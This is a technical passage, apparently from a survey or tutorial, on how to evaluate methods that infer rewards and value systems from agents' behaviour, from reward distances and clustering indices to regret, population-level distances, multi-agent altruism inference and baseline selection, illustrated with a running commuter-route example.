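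Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, which is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the inferred reward. The limit holds even if the environment changes, but it is only useful if the sample includes the steps that the policies take. The distance also depends on the sample. If the sample contains only routes A and B, the distance between the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 falls from 0.65 to 0. Adding the detours E and F to the original three routes reduces it to 0.12. An unsuitable sample can therefore make an estimate look better than it is under EPIC, as easy test pairs do under pairwise agreement.

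### What DARD and STARC changed

EPIC's averages include impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward for such a step is likely to be arbitrary, since nothing like it occurred in training. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's two stages but takes the next situations from a model of the environment, so nearly all the steps it uses are possible.

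Wulfe and colleagues tested this with a reward function that matched the true one on every possible step, apart from shaping, and gave random values on impossible ones. In a simulated navigation task, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. In a task with a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It gave a distance of 0.182 to a reward whose policy scored 82 and 0.165 to one whose policy scored 33. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064.

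However, DARD needs a model of the environment and assumes that the environment will stay much the same. It also works badly when neighbouring steps all have nearly equal rewards, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also deals with the way reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. The two reward functions for the riverside road, for example, have the same average but divide it differently between clear and jammed mornings. They rank all policies in the same order, but EPIC and DARD treat them as different. One version of STARC removes the difference by averaging over the outcomes of each action:

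adjusted reward = average over outcomes of [reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(present situation)]

Here V is the total reward an agent can expect from a situation onwards if it follows some fixed policy. The two V terms remove the shaping. STARC then divides each adjusted reward function by its overall size to remove the scale, and measures how far apart the two results are.

The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when the distance is small, optimising the inferred reward can do little harm, or regret, measured against the gap between the best and worst achievable totals. They show that the inferred reward sometimes favours a substantially worse policy when the distance is large. Neither guarantee holds for EPIC when regret is measured this way. In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small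 random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

Whether STARC is the better measure depends on the purpose. Its distance of zero for the riverside road holds only while half the mornings are jammed. If the city removes the jams, the two reward functions predict different choices, and EPIC's nonzero distance between them is correct. Researchers can recompute the STARC distance for the new environment if they know what it will be. Distances estimated from samples can also be far too high. For the robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the real distance is 0. But their estimates ranked the four reward functions they compared with the true one in the expected order, so such estimates are more useful for ranking methods than as absolute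 scores.

More recent criticism concerns how much data these distances need. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a 10 by 10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable steps, of which an agent that moves only to neighbouring cells can take fewer than 400. EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most of the steps in their averages are missing from the data. The most accurate versions of STARC need V, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy, and rewards were compared directly to avoid that computation. The paper's alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to the first stage to make it less sensitive to missing steps.

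Nyanhongo and colleagues also use reward distances to tell agents apart, a task closer to studying populations. They infer a reward function from each agent's behaviour and classify that function by the known reward functions nearest to it. Their distance was better than the older ones at placing rewards from the same agent close together and rewards from different agents far apart.

When the grounding is given and a method infers only the weights, shaping is hardly a concern and these distances are less necessary. The 2025 and 2026 studies of value systems rely mainly on pairwise agreement, which they extend from one agent to a society.

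### Three scores for a society

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from discordance, which is the opposite of agreement:

discordance = comparisons ranked differently ÷ comparisons made

From this they build three scores, all between 0 and 1:

- **Coherence** = 1 − the average discordance between the shared grounding and what each agent says about each value, such as which route is faster.
- **Representativeness** = 1 − the average discordance between each agent's preferences and the value system assigned to that agent.
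- **Conciseness** = the smallest discordance between any two of the society's value systems.

Suppose four commuters agree with the table of route scores but the fifth thinks route B is faster than A. The grounding then matches 14 of the 15 statements about speed and all 15 about thrift, so its coherence is 29/30, or about 0.97.

Coherence measures only the order of the options on each value, so a grounding can have perfect coherence and still be wrong. If route B scored (4, 4) instead of (6, 6), it would still be second on speed and second on thrift, and coherence would still be 1. But no weights could then make B the best route, because either A or C always scores at least 5, so no weights could represent the two commuters who take B. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a similar example as a reason to learn the grounding and the value systems together.

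The term "conciseness" is slightly misleading, because the score measures how different the value systems are, not how few there are. It indirectly favours having fewer systems, since the two most similar ones tend to become harder to distinguish as researchers add more.

None of these scores compares two agents directly. In the Swiss survey of train passengers that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues analysed in 2025, every passenger judged different pairs of journeys, so two passengers had no answers in common. But a value system can rank any pair of journeys, so the researchers chose indices that only compare value systems with passengers or with each other.

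### Trading fit against the number of groups

Representativeness alone would favour giving every agent its own value system. Both studies therefore combine it with conciseness, and each adapts an index from cluster analysis:

Dunn-style index (2025) = conciseness ÷ (1 − representativeness), where higher is better

Ray-Turi-style index (2026) = (1 − representativeness) ÷ (1 + conciseness), where lower is better

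The standard Ray-Turi index divides by conciseness alone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add 1 to the divisor because conciseness can easily be 0 and because they want representativeness to matter more. With this change, conciseness can at most halve the index.

The five commuters each compare A with B, A with C, and B with C, which makes 15 comparisons. Those at 0.9 and 0.7 rank the routes A, B, C. The commuter at 0.55 ranks them B, A, C, the one at 0.45 ranks them B, C, A, and the one at 0.2 ranks them C, B, A. The table shows the best results for each number of groups, with each value system written as a ranking:

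| Groups | Value systems | Comparisons matched | Representativeness | Conciseness | Dunn-style index | Ray-Turi-style index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAC | 10 of 15 | 0.67 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | ABC, BCA | 13 of 15 | 0.87 | 2/3 | 5 | 0.080 |
| 2 | ABC, CBA | 13 of 15 | 0.87 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.067 |
| 3 | ABC, BAC, BCA | 14 of 15 | 0.93 | 1/3 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 4 | ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA | 15 of 15 | 1 | 1/3 | infinite | 0 |
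| 5 | one per commuter | 15 of 15 | 1 | 0 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) | 0 |

With two groups, both solutions match 13 comparisons, and conciseness breaks the tie in favour of ABC and CBA, which disagree about every pair. The indices differ on whether to add a third group. The Dunn-style index falls from 7.5 to 5, so it favours two groups. The Ray-Turi-style index improves from 0.067 to 0.050, so it favours three. (Two other sets of three value systems do equally well on every score.)

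With four groups, one for each distinct ranking, both indices reach their best possible value. This happens in any society whose agents never make mistakes, provided the value systems can represent every ranking. Representativeness is then 1, so the Dunn-style index divides by zero and the Ray-Turi-style index is zero, however similar the groups are. The Ray-Turi-style index does not even rule out the fifth group, which only separates two commuters with the same ranking. A test with such agents is therefore weak evidence of how well either index would balance the two aims for real people, whose answers no grouping is likely to match perfectly.

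Conciseness compares two value systems, so it is undefined when there is only one, and neither index can be used to tell whether a society is divided at all. With the Swiss passengers, the Dunn-style index was best for two groups, but representativeness was 0.815, hardly better than the 0.807 for one group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used their own judgement as well as the index to choose three groups, with a representativeness of 0.845. Their method also used as many groups as they allowed in every run, with limits from 2 to 12, so it did not find the number by itself.

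Easy comparisons also distort these scores, making the same society look much more united. When the detours E and F are included, each commuter compares ten pairs. A single value system then matches 45 of the 50 comparisons, so its representativeness rises from 0.67 to 0.90. The conciseness of ABC and CBA falls from 1 to 0.3.

### Checking the groups against the known answer

None of the scores described so far uses the true groups, which are known in a simulation if the experimenter built them in. The simplest check is to compare the number of groups found with the true number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) gave one simulated society 5 value systems and another 14, and report how often each method found each number of groups.

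The number of groups is meaningful only if the data can separate them. If a method puts the commuters at 0.9 and 0.7 together, comparisons of A, B and C cannot reveal an error. The number also depends on how groups are defined. In some runs of the 2026 study, the method found two value systems that ranked trajectories differently but led to the same policy, so they count as two groups by preferences but one by behaviour.

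The right number of groups can also have the wrong members. Comparing the group labels directly doesn't help, because the numbering is arbitrary, and the inferred group 1 may be the true group 3. The Rand index avoids labels by looking at pairs of agents. It is the share of pairs that the true and inferred groupings treat alike, by putting the two agents together in both or apart in both. Some of this happens by chance, so the adjusted Rand index corrects for it:

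adjusted Rand index = (Rand index − value expected by chance) ÷ (1 − value expected by chance)

The expected value is the average over random groupings with the same group sizes. A perfect match scores 1, a random grouping scores about 0, and a worse-than-random one scores below 0.

Suppose the true groups are the commuters who take the same route: 0.9 and 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.2 alone. The value systems ABC and CBA divide them into two groups, with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55 in one and 0.45 and 0.2 in the other. This correctly groups or separates 6 of the 10 pairs of commuters. Chance alone would give 5.6, so the adjusted index is only 0.09. With ABC and BCA, the commuter at 0.55 fits both value systems equally well. Moving this commuter to the second group raises the adjusted index to 0.55 without changing representativeness or conciseness. Yet ABC and CBA do better on both the Dunn-style and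 the Ray-Turi-style index. A grouping can therefore fit the agents' answers well but match the true groups poorly.

The results table of the 2026 study gives the number of groups but no score for how accurately agents were assigned to them. Adding one would be easy, since the experimenters know which agents share a value system. They could also compare each agent's true weights with those of its assigned group, which would measure errors in assignment and errors in the weights together.

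### Minorities that the average hides

Representativeness is an average over agents, so a small group has little influence on it. For example, in a population of 100 commuters, 60 might rank the routes A, B, C, 35 might rank them B, A, C, and 5 might rank them C, B, A. If the researchers allow only two groups, the value systems ABC and BAC give a representativeness of 0.97, even though the last five commuters agree with their assigned value system on only one of the three comparisons between routes.

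Replacing BAC with CBA would represent these five perfectly, and the 35 would still match on two comparisons out of three. Yet the Dunn-style index falls from 10 to 8.6 and the Ray-Turi-style index worsens from 0.025 to 0.058, because both use the average discordance across agents. Dunn's original 1974 index divides by the largest distance within a group. If the 2025 version divided by the discordance of the worst-represented agent, ABC and CBA would score 3, better than the 0.5 for ABC and BAC.

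Reporting representativeness for each inferred group helps somewhat. For the Swiss passengers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report 0.845 overall, 0.865 for the largest group, and 0.797 and 0.816 for the other two. But group scores can miss a minority that has been absorbed into a larger group. The five commuters end up in the BAC group with 35 others, and that group still scores 0.92.

In a simulation, measuring representativeness within each true group, and reporting the lowest figure beside the average, exposes the problem. For the 100 commuters, the three figures are 1, 1 and 0.33. With real people, the true groups are unknown, so the nearest substitute is the spread of individual scores, which are noisy when each person answers few questions. The Swiss passengers made nine choices each, so one careless answer could lower someone's score by 11 percentage points. The worst score among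 388 people may therefore be due more to chance than to an overlooked value system.

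## Measuring whether behaviour was recovered

A method can rank every recorded trajectory correctly and still predict an agent's actions badly. Suppose a method learns a separate score for each route, without using weights, and puts A, B and C in the right order for the commuter at 0.9. The city also has route G, which nobody in the data has taken. G's scores are (1, 1), so this commuter would score it at 1. The method has no data on G and happens to score it at 12, so a policy trained on the method's scores takes G every morning.

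Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for the highest learned reward, and so tends to find options that the method has overestimated. In the 2026 study of simulated societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, one method achieved high agreement but produced useless policies.

The reverse also happens, as in Roadworld, where wrong weights led to the right routes. Researchers therefore have to test values and behaviour separately.

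### Counting visits

The most direct test compares how often the true and predicted agents take each action in each situation:

visit-count error = sum of |predicted visits − true visits| ÷ number of situation–action pairs

Suppose a commuter takes route A on seven mornings out of ten, B on three and C on none, and a method predicts five, four and one. The differences are 2, 1 and 1, totalling 4. Dividing by the number of situations (one) times the number of actions (three) gives an error of 4/3, or about 1.33. The method misplaced two mornings, because each misplaced morning counts twice in the total, once on the route the commuter took and once on the route the method predicted.

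The divisor makes this number hard to interpret. If the map had 97 more routes that nobody takes or expects anyone to take, the error would fall from 1.33 to 0.04, even though the same two mornings would still be wrong.

The Firefighters experiment has this problem. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report a final visit-count error below 0.005 for every agent when the method uses its learned grounding. They average over 1,200 situations and 7 actions, or 8,400 pairs. (Their table of features and actions accounts for only the 400 situations and 5 actions described earlier. A floor level and two movement actions, which appear in the appendix, probably explain the rest.)

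Whether 0.005 is small depends on what the counts add up to, which the article does not state. It takes its counting procedure from Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. That procedure starts with a probability of 1 at the starting point, uses the policy to spread it over the possible next situations, and adds up the probabilities from all the steps. *Watch This*, a 2016 paper on path planning, likewise describes the expert's visit frequency as a number of visits. Firefighters has no goal at which an episode ends early, so the counts should add up to the horizon of 50 steps. The table shows what would follow from this and from two other readings:

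| Reading | Average count per pair | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 8,400 pairs, counts add up to 50 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 2,000 pairs (400 × 5), counts add up to 50 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 8,400 pairs, counts add up to 1 | 0.00012 | 0.00024 |

On the first and most likely reading, an error of 0.005 would mean the method had misplaced 21 of the agent's 50 actions. On the second, it would have misplaced 5. On the third, every possible policy would pass.

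The true error is probably much smaller than the bound. The article does not explain its bound, which most likely comes from rounding. The legend of the article's learning curves shows the final error to two decimal places, so any error below 0.005 appears as 0.00.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate check. They generated 1,000 trajectories from each true policy and each learned one. Average scores for professionalism and proximity differed by at most 0.021 between a true policy and its learned counterpart, while agents with neighbouring weights differed by at least 0.092 on each value. The learned policies are therefore much closer to their own agents than to neighbouring ones, at least in average scores. Reporting the unrounded visit-count error beside the error between two neighbouring agents would have shown whether the same is true of the actions themselves.

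### Regret

Visit counts treat all mistakes as equally serious. Regret instead measures how much true reward the agent loses by following the policy that is best for the inferred reward. Suppose a method infers a speed weight of 0.55 for the commuter whose true weight is 0.9, and the resulting policy takes route B. The commuter's true reward is 6 for B and 9 for A, so the regret is 3. Researchers often divide regret by the gap between the best and worst options so that they can compare agents with different reward scales. Here the gap is 9 − 1 = 8, which gives a normalized regret of 0.375.

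A policy with low regret would serve the agent well, but it may not predict what the agent will do. Suppose the commuter at 0.7 makes mistakes according to the exponential formula with β at 1. This commuter takes A on about 72% of mornings, B on 27% and C on 1%. A policy that always takes A has no regret but is wrong on 28% of mornings. A policy that reproduces the commuter's mixture exactly has a regret of about 0.32, because it reproduces the mistakes. Regret is therefore the right measure for an assistant that chooses on someone's behalf, and visit counts are better for forecasting traffic.

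### Sets of policies

A society whose members have different values needs more than one policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, look for an approximately Pareto-optimal policy for each group. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. The commuters' routes A (10, 0), B (6, 6) and C (0, 10) are on the front, but the detour E (0.5, 0.5) is not, because B scores higher on both values.

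Agents who follow the linear formula never choose some points on the front. A route H with scores of (4, 7) would be on the front, since no other route matches or exceeds it in both speed and thrift. But H beats B only for speed weights below 1/3 and beats C only for speed weights above 3/7, so no commuter with fixed weights would choose it. If a real person took H, a method that assumes linear weights could explain the choice only as a mistake.

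Hypervolume summarises a set of policies in one number. With two values, it is the area of the region that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that the researcher chooses. Maximum utility loss measures how far the learned set falls short for the worst-served agent. It is the largest gap, across all possible sets of weights, between the best score that any policy can achieve and the best score within the learned set.

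The two measures can disagree. This table uses a reference point of (−1, −1):

| Learned set | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 57 | 0 |
| B, C | 53 | 4 |
| A, C | 21 | 1 |

Losing B removes nearly two-thirds of the hypervolume, yet no commuter would lose more than 1 point, because those who prefer B also score A or C at 5 or more. Losing A barely changes the hypervolume, but the score of a commuter who cares only about speed drops from 10 to 6. With a reference point of (0, 0), losing A would not change the hypervolume.

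Neither measure uses the weights of the agents in the population, so a method could ignore every agent, compute the whole front from the grounding, and get a perfect score on both. The measures show whether a suitable policy exists for each possible agent, but researchers still have to check that each agent was matched with the right one.

### Comparing whole populations

For many purposes the individual agent matters less than the distribution, meaning the share of the population that takes each action or gives each answer. Three distances are common:

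- **Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It equals the share of the population that would have to change its answer to make the two distributions match.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p and q are the shares for one answer and m is their average, the answer contributes ½ p log(p/m) + ½ q log(q/m). With logarithms to base 2, the total runs from 0 to 1.
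- **Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. It needs a notion of distance between answers, such as points on a rating scale.

Of the five commuters, 40% take A, 40% take B and 20% take C. One method predicts 60%, 20% and 20%, and another predicts 50%, 50% and 0%. Total variation is 0.2 for both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.039 for the first and 0.108 for the second, which leaves out route C altogether. It is therefore the more useful of the two for detecting a lost minority. (Some researchers report its square root, which would be 0.20 and 0.33, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

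Unlike total variation, Wasserstein distance accounts for how far off the simulated answers are. Suppose 20 people out of 100 answer 4 on a five-point scale, but a simulation has them answer 5 and matches everyone else. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are both 0.2. If those 20 people had actually answered 1 and the simulation still had them answer 5, total variation would still be 0.2, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.8.

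A simulation can match the true average and still get the spread of answers wrong. Suppose half of the commuters in a city rate a congestion charge at 1 and the other half rate it at 5. The average is 3 and the variance is 4. A simulation in which half the commuters answer 2 and half answer 4 also has an average of 3, but its variance is only 1. The ratio of simulated to true variance is 0.25, whereas a match would give 1. Ratios well below 1 are a known problem in populations simulated by language models.

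Even a variance ratio of 1 does not show that the simulated distribution of answers matches the true one. Suppose half the true population answers 2 and half answers 4, while one-eighth of the simulated population answers 1, three-quarters answer 3 and one-eighth answer 5. Both populations have an average of 3 and a variance of 1, but they share no answers. The total variation distance is at its maximum of 1, and the Wasserstein distance is 1 point.

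Matching distributions can in turn hide errors about individuals. Suppose a method predicts these routes:

| Weight on speed | True route | Predicted route | Points lost on the predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | C | 8 |
| 0.7 | A | B | 1 |
| 0.55 | B | A | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | B | A | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | C | B | 2 |

The predicted totals are right, with two commuters on A, two on B and one on C, so every distance between the predicted and actual distributions is 0. But every individual prediction is wrong. This may not matter to a planner who wants to know the load on each road. If the method inferred the right set of weights but assigned them to the wrong people, its totals would stay right after any change that affects everyone equally. They could be wrong if the city gave a discount only to residents of one district, because the totals would then depend on which values those residents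 hold.

### Agents who respond to one another

All these measures are harder to interpret when an agent's behaviour depends on its partners. A cook who passes a colleague an onion may enjoy passing onions or want the colleague to do well. Suppose passing an onion is worth 2 points to the cook in total and gives the colleague 2 points. The cook might get a personal reward of 2 and not care about the colleague, or get no personal reward and value the colleague's points as much as their own. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the cook works with someone who gains nothing from onions.

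Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a method. They model what an agent maximises as:

agent's reward = own intrinsic reward + λ × average intrinsic reward of the others in its group

The number λ represents how altruistic an agent is. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 values the others' average welfare as much as its own, and one with a negative λ is willing to accept a loss to harm them. The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each agent has the same λ towards every partner. Both assumptions are doubtful for people, who often learn about their colleagues slowly and like some more than others.

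Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even when λ is known, one group's behaviour determines the intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping, as with a single agent. If each agent is observed in two groups, and its surroundings behave differently enough in each, the data determine λ exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the necessary groups. The proof assumes that the agents have reached an equilibrium in which each chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with expected reward, given what the others do. Villin and Dimitrakakis concede that it is hard to check in practice whether an agent's surroundings behave differently enough.

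Two methods have been proposed for inferring the agents' rewards. The Direct Reward Posterior (DRP) evaluates each candidate reward by how probable the observed actions would be in equilibrium under it. The Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior (PORP) first infers which policies the agents are likely to be following, then assigns higher probability to rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. One version of PORP, QIG, measures how close the policies are to optimal by the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy. Another version, PSG, which requires less computation, uses the distance between each agent's policy and its exponential response to the other agents.

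The first test used randomly generated games with 3 players, 512 situations and 5 actions. Four agents took turns to play in four different groups, with λ drawn evenly from −5 to 5. Every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps in total. The baselines were two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to the altruism model. These learned from one group only, but received the true level of randomness in the agents' choices, which the new methods had to infer. The table gives the squared error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1:

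| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| PORP with QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

If random guessing means picking any number from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6. Always answering 0 would give an error of about 0.5, so both baselines do worse than that. The methods rank in the same order by error in the intrinsic rewards, where PORP-PSG's error is about 23 times smaller than MAMQL's.

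The right-hand column gives the fairest comparison with the baselines because every method there uses data from one group. PORP-PSG's lead over MAMQL is much smaller in that column, so much of its advantage comes from the extra groups. DRP does almost as well without them in these games. It was less reliable in a second set of games with 4 players, where its results got worse as the amount of data grew, perhaps because its equilibria became harder to fit. In those games, moving from one group to five greatly reduced inference errors. Adding more groups beyond that involved a trade-off because each group then supplied fewer trajectories.

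The agents in all these games followed the exponential equilibrium, which DRP assumes and under which the PSG measure is zero. The results are therefore good evidence that using varied groups makes it possible to separate altruism from intrinsic reward when the model of choice is correct. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures capture human irrationality.

### A kitchen with a new partner

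The second experiment tested behaviour at altruism levels absent from the training data. It used a simulated kitchen with 3,420 situations, modelled on the video game Overcooked. Three chefs worked in pairs. One earned reward for delivering dishes, one for cooking and one for both. All had λ between −0.25 and 0, which made them selfish or slightly hostile. Each method learned from 1,000 trajectories and then built an artificial partner for one of the chefs. Villin and Dimitrakakis set the partner's λ to values from −8 to 8 and compared the partner with an oracle that had access to the true rewards.

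"Action error" below is the average divergence from the oracle's choice of actions. "Chef's value error" is the difference between how well the remaining chef did with the learned partner and with the oracle. Behaviour cloning copies the observed actions without inferring any rewards.

| Method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Action error | Chef's value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP-PSG, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
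| PORP-PSG, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

PORP-PSG with three pairs stayed close to the oracle across the whole range of λ, the partner's intended altruism, although it had learned only from unhelpful chefs. With MAMQL, raising λ did not help the chef and sometimes did harm. This is expected if the partner inferred the chef's goal incorrectly, since a higher λ makes it pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

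Behaviour cloning had the second-lowest action error but the highest value error. A partner can match most of the oracle's actions and still get the few that matter to its colleague wrong. A test with interacting agents should therefore measure the effects on others as well as the actions.

The small errors in λ are weak evidence that it was recovered. If the scale is again set by guesses between −5 and 5, an error of 0.008 means that estimates typically miss by about 0.26, which is as wide as the whole range from which the chefs' λ came. Always answering 0 would give a smaller error, about 0.0025. This does not weaken the main result, because the artificial partner uses a λ chosen by the experimenter and needs only the chefs' intrinsic rewards.

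### Changing the partners and the rules

The kitchen test changed one partner but kept the same kitchen. The historical model for broader tests is Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021 and later expanded as Melting Pot 2.0. Researchers train their agents in a game and then place them with a background population of agents they have not met. The trained agents are the majority in some scenarios and have to fit in with the background population in others. A 2024 contest based on Concordia, a text-based simulator, applied a similar idea to language-model agents, which had to negotiate and cooperate in unfamiliar situations.

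These tests score how well the agents do for themselves. To test an inference, researchers can use the same design but score how similarly the true and inferred agents behave when placed with the same new partners.

Testing with a new partner can expose an error that no amount of the original data would reveal. Suppose the commuter with a speed weight of 0.2 ignores the route scores and copies a neighbour who takes route A. A method that is fitted to this commuter alone infers a speed weight above 0.6 and predicts A every morning, with a visit-count error of 0. If the neighbour moves away and the next one takes C, the commuter switches to C, but the method still predicts A and is wrong every morning.

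Testing under changed rules also distinguishes methods that learn rewards from those that copy actions. If a road closes, an inferred reward can be used to compute a new policy, whereas a copied policy provides no guidance for situations outside its data. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore tested their learned rewards in transfer scenarios as well as in the scenarios where the demonstrations were collected.

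The change has to be large enough to alter what the true agents do. Suppose a toll lowers route A's thrift score from 0 to −4. The commuter at 0.9 now scores A at 8.6 and stays on it, while the commuter at 0.7 scores it at 5.8 and moves to B. The other three stay where they are because they were not using A. A forecast that nobody changes route is therefore right for four of the five commuters and wrong only for the one at 0.7. The same is true of a method that wrongly inferred 0.9 for both drivers on A.

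## Choosing the baselines

The forecast that nobody changes route after the toll is correct for four of the five commuters and uses no information about values, so matching that score is not evidence that a method has inferred their values. The value systems ABC and CBA match 13 of the commuters' 15 comparisons, and judging that score also requires knowing what else could have achieved it. Each baseline therefore tests a different explanation for a method's score.

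### Is there anything to learn?

Tossing a coin for each comparison gets 7.5 of the 15 right on average. Giving everyone equal weights scores A, B and C at 5, 6 and 5, which gets seven of the ten comparisons involving B right and leaves A and C tied in the other five. The total is 9.5 if a tie counts as half right, but 7 if it counts as wrong, which is worse than the coin, so researchers need to state their rule for ties. Predicting the most common answer to each question gets 10 right, the most that any rule can get if it gives every commuter the same answer.

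These floors take almost no effort to run. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends a random baseline in most experiments. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recall that a reviewer asked one of them to add a random player to a paper on the card game hearts. Comparison with the random player showed that the paper's program and its rivals all played very well, which readers could not have judged if the programs had been compared only with each other.

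Chance is too weak a baseline when most agents give the same answer. If 95 of 100 commuters take route A, a method that predicts 90 of them correctly easily beats chance but does worse than always predicting A. Always predicting the most common answer is then a better baseline, but it requires many agents to answer the same questions. The Swiss train passengers discussed earlier all judged different journeys, so this baseline was not available for them.

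### Do individual differences matter?

A method that finds several value systems should outperform a single value system shared by everyone. For the commuters, this means matching more than the 10 comparisons that BAC matches. Adding a second group hardly improved the fit for the Swiss passengers.

The comparison is unfair if researchers pick the shared weights arbitrarily instead of fitting them to the same data. For example, a shared ranking of CBA matches only 6 of the commuters' comparisons, so almost any grouping would look good next to it.

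Even a fitted baseline can be too easy to beat in a simulation, because the experimenter decides how much the agents differ. If half the commuters cared only about speed and half only about thrift, any shared ranking would match exactly half of their comparisons. A large margin over that baseline would then be due as much to the division among the commuters as to the method. Testing the method on several societies, from nearly uniform to sharply divided, shows how much agents must differ before it improves on the baseline.

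### Do explicit values help?

Some methods predict choices without representing values, such as behaviour cloning or a neural network that maps the features of the options directly to a choice. If these methods do as well as value inference on every test, the inferred values may still be a readable summary, but they have not improved the predictions.

The tests should include new situations. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews research on how people value lotteries. Flexible machine-learning models predicted better than economic models within one domain, but worse when trained in one domain and tested in another with different lotteries. Testing only familiar situations therefore favours imitation and leaves out the cases in which explicit values should help most. Scoring imitation on its weights would be equally unfair, since it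 does not estimate any.

The logit model is a simpler rival that does use weights, and it is standard in research on transport choices:

probability of choosing X = exp(a × speed of X + b × thrift of X) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all the options)

With two options, ordinary logit is the Bradley-Terry model. For the commuter with a weight of 0.7 and β = 1, the coefficients a and b are 0.7 and 0.3. Their sum is always β, so dividing each by β gives the weights. Ordinary logit therefore recovers a value system when the grounding is known and each choice is a single step. A more elaborate method has to show an advantage on problems that logit handles badly, such as trips with too many possible routes to list.

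### Which part of the method does the work?

When a method learns the grounding, the weights and the groups together, a good total score does not show which part was responsible. An ablation removes or replaces one part and leaves the rest unchanged. To test a new way of assigning agents to groups, for example, researchers would change only the assignment rule and keep the same grounding and fitting procedure. Patterson and colleagues suggest adding the new part to two existing algorithms and comparing each with its own original version, because a comparison between the two algorithms would reflect several differences at once.

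An ablation can wrongly make a part look essential if the researchers tuned everything else to work with that part and did not retune after removing it. It can also make a useful part look useless if another part makes up for its absence.

### Is it better than the best rival?

Researchers choose the baselines for their own methods, and that choice affects the result. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports that in studies of feature selection, the automated choice of which variables a model should use, the new method's win rate falls as the number of baselines or datasets grows.

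Published scores for competing methods are also often too low. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that in 67.1% of the papers it analysed, at least one method already had a significantly better score on record elsewhere at the time of publication. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two similar cases. In the first, a replication of seven papers on the reasoning of language models found that the claimed improvements depended on under-reported starting scores. In the second, from another field, 76 papers claimed that machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard numerical methods, but 60 of them under-reported how well the standard methods did.

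A method that genuinely beats its baselines may still not beat them on other problems. Patterson and colleagues doubt that methods' ranking on a few test environments is a good guide to their ranking on others. They argue that an explanation of why one method does better is more likely to generalise.

### How much room is left?

An oracle is a baseline that receives some of the ground truth the tested method has to infer. Different oracles help locate different errors. For example, an oracle given the true grounding but not the weights shows how much accuracy the method loses by learning the grounding, and one given the true groups shows how much it loses by assigning agents to the wrong groups. An oracle's accuracy is not always an upper limit, because if the oracle has to train a policy on the true rewards, the training can go badly and a method with worse information may beat it.

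The noise ceiling is the best score possible given that agents do not always repeat their own answers. Suppose the five commuters make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. A forecaster who knew all their weights would do best by predicting each commuter's more likely answer, and would be right in 12.8 of the 15 comparisons on average, or 85%.

Asking the same questions twice and counting the repeated answers gives too low an estimate of the ceiling, because either answer could be a mistake. These commuters would answer the same way both times in only 79% of comparisons, so a method that scores 82% would exceed that estimate and still be below the ceiling. Experimenters can compute the ceiling exactly for simulated agents whose error rates they set, but they have to estimate it for real people.

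### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine a floor and a ceiling in one ratio:

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) ÷ (error of naive rule − smallest possible error)

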